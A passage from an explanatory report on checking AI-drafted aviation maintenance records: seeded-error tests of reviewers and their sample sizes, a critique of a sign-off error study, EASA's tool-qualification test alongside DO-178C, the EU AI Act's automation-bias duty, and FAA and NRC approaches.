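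5. **Let reviewers work normally.** The test packages arrive at different times of the shift, since detection can fall as a shift goes on. CASRA (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, cites a study in which busy screeners' detection had started to fall after ten minutes.
6. **Score the result.** A catch counts only if the reviewer identifies the actual fault. The coordinator also counts the right claims that the reviewer rejected, because someone who rejected everything would otherwise score 100%.
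7. **Remove the errors.** The coordinator ticks off every false entry against the list and deletes the test copy, along with any exports, backups and copies in the AI tool's document library. A second person searches the live records for the listed identifiers and signs that none are there.
8. **Explain the misses.** Reviewers see what they missed and which document would have exposed it.

Planting false claims among the live ones would be more realistic, but it is hardly worth the risk that one software fault could send a false claim into the aircraft's records.

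People can game this test too. Reviewers may warn each other about a test package, and a manager who wants good figures can choose easy errors. *Counting the Bandages* also cites research showing that tests with seeded defects can overstate how well reviewers detect errors. The mistakes people think to plant may be more obvious than those a tool makes on its own.

### How many seeded errors are enough

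A team that catches all 60 seeded errors in a test could still have a miss rate of up to about 5%, at 95% confidence. If its true miss rate were *m*, the chance of a perfect score would be (1 − *m*)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *m* is 4.9%. This limit applies only to errors like those in the test. A team that caught 60 wrong maintenance intervals may be much worse at noticing missing airworthiness directives.

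Detecting a decline takes many more. Suppose an organisation wants to know whether its detection rate has fallen from 90% to 80% since last year. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, the number of seeded errors needed in each period is approximately:

- *n* = 7.85 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power. The organisation needs about 200 seeded errors each year to detect a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%, and would still miss a real fall of this size one time in five. Catching 18 out of 20 one year and 16 out of 20 the next could easily be chance.

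Few maintenance organisations could run a test of this size often. If 3% of claims were seeded, about the rate at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, a test with 200 seeded errors would take almost 6,700 claims and some 670 hours of checking. Seeding 10% would cut that to 200 hours, but reviewers who met errors so often would probably search harder than usual. The number of seeded errors required is also higher than the formula gives, because the formula treats every result as independent, and results from the same few reviewers are not. A small organisation can still detect a collapse, such as a fall from 90% to 60%, with only about 30 seeded errors in each period.

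### The repair-organisation study of sign-off errors

Dela Peña (2026), in *Quantifying Safety-II in Aviation Maintenance*, took another approach and judged the wording of log entries. For the first two to four weeks, software analysed entries without intervening. For the next eight to 12 weeks, it warned technicians about vague wording, missing component names and missing confirmations, but they could ignore the warnings. In the last eight to 12 weeks, it also prompted them to tick confirmation boxes and fill in a few fields.

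One example originally read "Checked actuator – appears OK, follow up next shift." After a warning, the technician who took over the job specified the component, its condition and when to check it again.

Dela Peña modelled weekly sign-off errors per 1,000 tasks. The rate ratios below are from the paper, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Effect | Rate ratio | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
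| Weekly trend before the warnings | 1.083 | Errors rising 8.3% a week |
| Immediate change when warnings began | 0.699 | 30% drop |
| Change in trend after the warnings | 0.913 | Errors now falling 1.1% a week |
| Immediate change when prompts began | 0.723 | 28% drop |
| Change in trend after the prompts | 1.014 | Errors roughly level |

The study is weak evidence that the software caused the two drops of nearly 30%, because it had one site and no comparison group. The table of ratios gives no confidence intervals, and two to four weeks is very little data to estimate a trend from. If the warnings began after a few unusually bad weeks, errors would probably have fallen anyway. Dela Peña acknowledges this possibility, along with seasonal effects and other changes at the site. The analysis showed no similar drops when it used false start dates, which makes a gradual drift less likely but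 doesn't rule out another change made at the same time as the warnings.

Some details also reduce confidence in the results. The paper describes the setting as a repair facility "or" a training laboratory, and gives a value of about 1.5 for a measure that can't exceed 1. It also describes a continued decline after the prompts, but its own ratios imply almost no further decline.

Even if the drops are real, they are better evidence of clearer entries than of more checking. The software measured whether technicians wrote specific entries and recorded confirmations, not whether they opened a source document. Ticking the new box would improve the confirmation score whether or not anyone had checked. The paper doesn't define a sign-off error, so some of these errors may have been missing details that the prompts asked for. Rework and faults missed before aircraft left the hangar would have been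 more convincing outcomes. Dela Peña lists both as primary measures, but the table of effects covers only sign-off errors.

Clearer entries help the next reader, but an AI draft could avoid all of these warnings and still give the wrong due time.

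## When do regulators accept a human check in place of proof that the tool is reliable?

Seeded errors measure how well reviewers check. An organisation could instead test the tool and show that it rarely makes mistakes, so that less depends on the reviewers. Regulators have to decide when a human check can replace that proof.

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation directors, EASA (2026) proposed when approved organisations, including maintenance organisations, should qualify their AI tools. Qualifying a tool means producing formal evidence that people can rely on it for a task without checking its output each time. An organisation may not need to qualify a tool if it fully and independently verifies the tool's outputs. If it relies on an output in a safety-related activity without that verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

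The paper is not a rule. EASA offers it as a reference point for other authorities, and it doesn't define "fully" or "independently".

### Where the test comes from

The idea is much older than current AI. DO-178C, the standard that aircraft software developers normally follow, was published in 2011. It describes the reviews, analyses and tests that the software must pass. Developers have to qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates one of the standard's processes and nobody verifies its output in the way the standard specifies. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out the evidence that qualification requires.

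Suppose a program turns engineers' diagrams into code for a flight computer. If the engineers review and test that code as thoroughly as code written by a person, the program needs no qualification, even if it often makes mistakes. They have to qualify the program if they skip the review because they trust it.

The amount of evidence required depends on what the tool could get wrong and how critical the software is. A software failure could be catastrophic at level A but could have only minor effects at level D. The numbers in the table are tool qualification levels, from 1 (most demanding) to 5.

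| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft's software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Miss an error, when the developer also uses its result to justify dropping other work | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Miss an error in the check that it automates | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At level 5, the developer mainly has to state what the tool must do and test that it does this in the setting where it will be used. Level 1 also requires evidence of how the tool's makers designed, coded and tested it.

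These standards apply to software that flies, so they are only an analogy for records tools. An AI that drafts a compliance list is like the tools in the first row, because it can put an error into the record. A tool that looks for missing signatures belongs in the third row if staff stop looking for them by hand, and in the second if the hangar also cancels its regular records audit because the tool finds so little. Bluetail claims that its Compliance Check removes the need to cross-reference records by hand, and relying on a tool in that way would require qualification.

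### Three uses of an AI tool

EASA's test gives different results for three uses that a manager might consider equally safe because each involves a qualified person.

| Use | What the person verifies | What remains unverified | Qualification under EASA's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a manual page | The page, read in the official manual | Whether the search missed a relevant page | Probably not needed |
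| Drafting a directive list, with every line checked | Each statement on the list | Whether the list is complete | Needed, unless someone also checks for omissions |
| Drafting the same list, with a sample checked | The sampled statements | All other lines, and whether the list is complete | Needed |

In the first use, the technician works from the certified page, so the tool can't change the procedure. The technician can check the title and the aircraft types listed to confirm that the page is the right one. This use no longer meets the test when the search finds nothing and the technician concludes that the manual has no procedure for the job, because nobody has verified that conclusion.

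In the second use, the reviewer looks up the current revision and the log entry for every line. This verifies the entries on the list, but not that the list is complete, as the missing propeller directive showed. A reviewer who also builds a separate list of directives to find omissions has done much of the work that the tool was meant to save. An organisation that claims the exemption therefore always has an incentive to check less than it promised.

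DO-178C treats verification as independent when someone other than the item's developer does it. If that definition applied to an AI's draft, any human reviewer would qualify, because no human wrote it. But for compliance claims, the reviewer's sources need to be independent too, or the reviewer may repeat the tool's mistake.

The third use fails the test more plainly. Suppose the list has 200 lines, four of them wrong, and the reviewer checks 40 at random. The sample will contain 0.8 wrong lines on average, and there is a 41% chance it will contain none. The organisation relies on the other 160 lines without verifying them. The sample is still useful as evidence of the tool's reliability, which is the kind of evidence qualification requires.

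Reviewers who check everything can also miss errors. In the CSIRO experiment, people who had the full source document still accepted about a quarter of the wrong answers. EASA's wording doesn't specify whether an organisation must show only that its reviewers check everything, or also how often they catch errors.

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, requires developers to judge whether a faulty tool could introduce or miss an error, and how confident they are that they would prevent or detect it. If that confidence is high, the tool needs no qualification. As confidence falls, developers must provide more evidence. The standard sets no percentage for "high", but a hangar whose reviewers caught only 60% of deliberately planted errors would struggle to claim high confidence.

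### EASA's two proposals

EASA's plan for AI rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists continuing airworthiness among the regulations EASA intends to amend. Those affected include maintenance organisations and the organisations that manage airworthiness for owners. The plan starts with a general framework and guidance on how to comply, then adapts the rules for each part of aviation.

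EASA published the first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, for comment on 10 November 2025. EASA says it contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the regulatory team at the training company CAE describes the requirements as high-level and independent of any technology, with a focus on the expected level of automation, the degree of human oversight required and the risks of using AI.

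EASA has also moved over-reliance from its ethics objectives to its human factors objectives, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides from EASA's representative in Southeast Asia. This seems sensible, because the experiments on automation bias point to workload, training and screen design, which are all human factors issues.

EASA writes in its September paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The human role has to be clear and workable, with training, alerts and a way to override the system. EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. It would not be realistic for the reviewer with 200 claims to check in one shift.

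In June 2026, EASA published the proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper, which is not binding, and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says it extends earlier guidance to "advanced automation", where the human user may supervise remotely or be absent. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog's summary of the opening chapters, reports that the paper covers large language models but strictly limits how critical a task an off-the-shelf model may do. The post also describes "delegated oversight", in which a separate system does the monitoring instead of a human.

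Most records tools are at a lower level of EASA's scale. A tool that drafts a list for a signer is Level 1 (assistance) because the person makes the decision. Software that closed directives in the record by itself while someone supervised would probably be Level 2, where the AI makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight.

The second proposal is more likely to affect work in a hangar. Bailey reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the first was part of a two-stage process, and Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* gave 2026 as the expected year for the second. It doesn't seem to have appeared by early September. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, a list with entries up to 28 April 2026, includes only one proposal on AI, and the September paper mentions no other. EASA lists consultations with selected groups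 separately, so a draft may have been circulating among those groups.

It's also unclear which part of EASA's programme will cover tools like these. Waller shows "AI-based tools" separately from the rulemaking and the concept paper. At a 2025 conference, EASA held a panel on AI tools within approved organisations and heard from the Lufthansa Group about a language-model troubleshooting assistant. Maintenance organisations are therefore within the planned scope of the rules, but the verification test in the September paper does not bind them. For now, their use of AI falls under their existing duties to verify and record maintenance.

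### Automation bias in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable those people to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found little in the law's drafting history to explain why it names only this one.

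Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticise the Act for placing the duty to enable awareness of automation bias on the provider, when over-reliance occurs in the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. The provider controls the screen design and instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, staffing and much of the training. Article 26 requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Articles 14 and 26 should be read together, so that deployers share the duty for the causes they control.

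Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that providers may do no more than show a notice. They argue that this would not satisfy Article 14, which requires oversight to be effective. The results for the "Verify" prompt in Skitka's experiment suggest that a notice would achieve little. A provider might also overcorrect and design its system so that people reject too many correct outputs, and the deployer would bear the consequences.

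Enforcement would be difficult because one wrong decision isn't enough to show that automation bias caused it, and repeating the work as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine what reviewers were told and the time stamps on their decisions. They add that people disagree about the right answer for many decisions, such as whether a hiring process was fair. This is less of a problem for airworthiness directives, where an error is usually clear even if its cause is not.

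Article 14 probably doesn't apply directly to a hangar's records tool. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as education and public services, but not aircraft maintenance. The Act's other high-risk category covers products and their safety components. A safety component is roughly a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property, and software in a records office is hard to describe as part of an aircraft.

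For aviation, Article 108 instead amends the EU's main aviation safety law so that the Commission must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems when it writes rules for AI safety components. These requirements include Article 14 but not Article 26, which is in the next section of the Act. The imbalance that Laux and Ruschemeier criticise could therefore carry over into aviation, although Part-145 already requires maintenance organisations to consider human performance limits when they plan work and shifts.

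Amendments to the Act have also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Neither date is a deadline for maintenance records tools. If EASA writes a similar duty into the maintenance rules, the date will depend on those rules.

### The FAA and the US nuclear regulator

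The FAA accepts DO-178C and DO-330 for aircraft software, so it already applies the same principle there. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) favours introducing AI step by step, starting with lower-risk uses, and relying on existing aviation rules where possible. It also advises against treating AI as a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and use it. The roadmap is a plan for future work and contains no test like EASA's for office tools.

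For maintenance records, the American rules in effect accept the human check by default. They specify what an entry must contain and who must sign it, whether a person or a program drafted it. This makes new tools easy to adopt, but the record-keeping rule doesn't require the signer to show how much they checked. The FAA and EASA may align their approaches more closely, since Halldale lists the FAA among the members of the group that helped develop EASA's first proposal.

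The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long offered a choice similar to EASA's. It endorses NQA-1, a quality standard for nuclear plants, which requires engineers either to verify a design analysis program before relying on it or to verify its results each time they use it. The NRC's own quality rules require someone other than the original designer to check a design, and suggest methods such as a different or simplified calculation.

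Checking a calculation by a second method is like having a reviewer work out when an inspection is due before seeing the draft. But the standard was meant for programs that calculate something, such as the stress in a pipe. It is harder to apply to an AI's summary of a safety case, which could leave out the most important weakness even if every sentence is accurate.

In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023), the NRC sorts uses of AI by how much of the decision people keep, from systems that offer insight to fully autonomous ones, and expects more scrutiny as human involvement decreases. On that scale, a tool that only advises would get the least scrutiny. However, the scale is based on who is meant to decide. A reviewer who approves 200 drafts without opening a source has in practice left the decision to the tool.

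### Qualifying the tool or the whole workflow

Siddique thinks regulators should qualify the tool together with the way people use it. Existing standards are based on whether a tool's output is correct and, if it isn't, whether someone would catch the error. Under these standards, a plausible but incomplete list of hazards is not a malfunction, even though it may narrow the reviewer's own search. Siddique makes the same criticism of ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, a draft standard on AI and functional safety that has an annex on AI tools.

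Two hazard analyses can look identical even though engineers worked out one and merely edited the other. Siddique therefore suggests that assessors find out three things:

1. For each activity, did the person or the AI go first, or did they work separately?
2. If the AI went first, is there evidence that it is good enough for its draft not to make the result worse?
3. How many of the findings came from the AI and had only light editing from people?

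The regulator's approval would also cover the time allowed for review. A manager who cut an analysis from 40 hours to 24 because the AI was fast would be making a safety decision and would have to justify it.

The proposal addresses weaknesses in EASA's test. It would distinguish a reviewer who searches the authority's database before seeing the draft from one who only follows the draft's links. It would also make it harder to claim the exemption by citing a written procedure that staff have no time to follow.

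But regulators don't yet have the measurements they would need. The values in Siddique's model are only illustrative, so an assessor who asked the second question would have no reliable number to compare the answer with. Workflows also change more easily than software, so a hangar could win approval with four reviewers on the night shift and have only two a few months later. And the Nimrod sign-offs showed that people don't always follow a defined process.

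Tool qualification has practical advantages. An organisation can rerun the same test after the supplier updates the model, and a supplier can do much of the testing once for all its customers. The two approaches also differ less than Siddique suggests, because under DO-330 the developer qualifies a tool only for a stated use, at a level that depends partly on which other checks the developer drops. The standard doesn't cover how the tool's draft affects the person who reads it.

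Standards bodies are still working on standards for tools that learn from data. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a presentation from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists the ISO draft as unfinished and a joint European and American aviation standard on AI, ED-324/ARP6983, as due at the end of 2026.

Testing the tool could show how often it leaves an applicable directive off a list, which line-by-line review of the list cannot. Suppose a supplier ran the tool on 75 aircraft, each with about 40 applicable directives that experts had already identified. If the tool missed none of the 3,000, the omission rate would be below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. The real uncertainty would be larger because many of those aircraft would share directives, and the result would not cover a rare aircraft type that the supplier had left out of the test.
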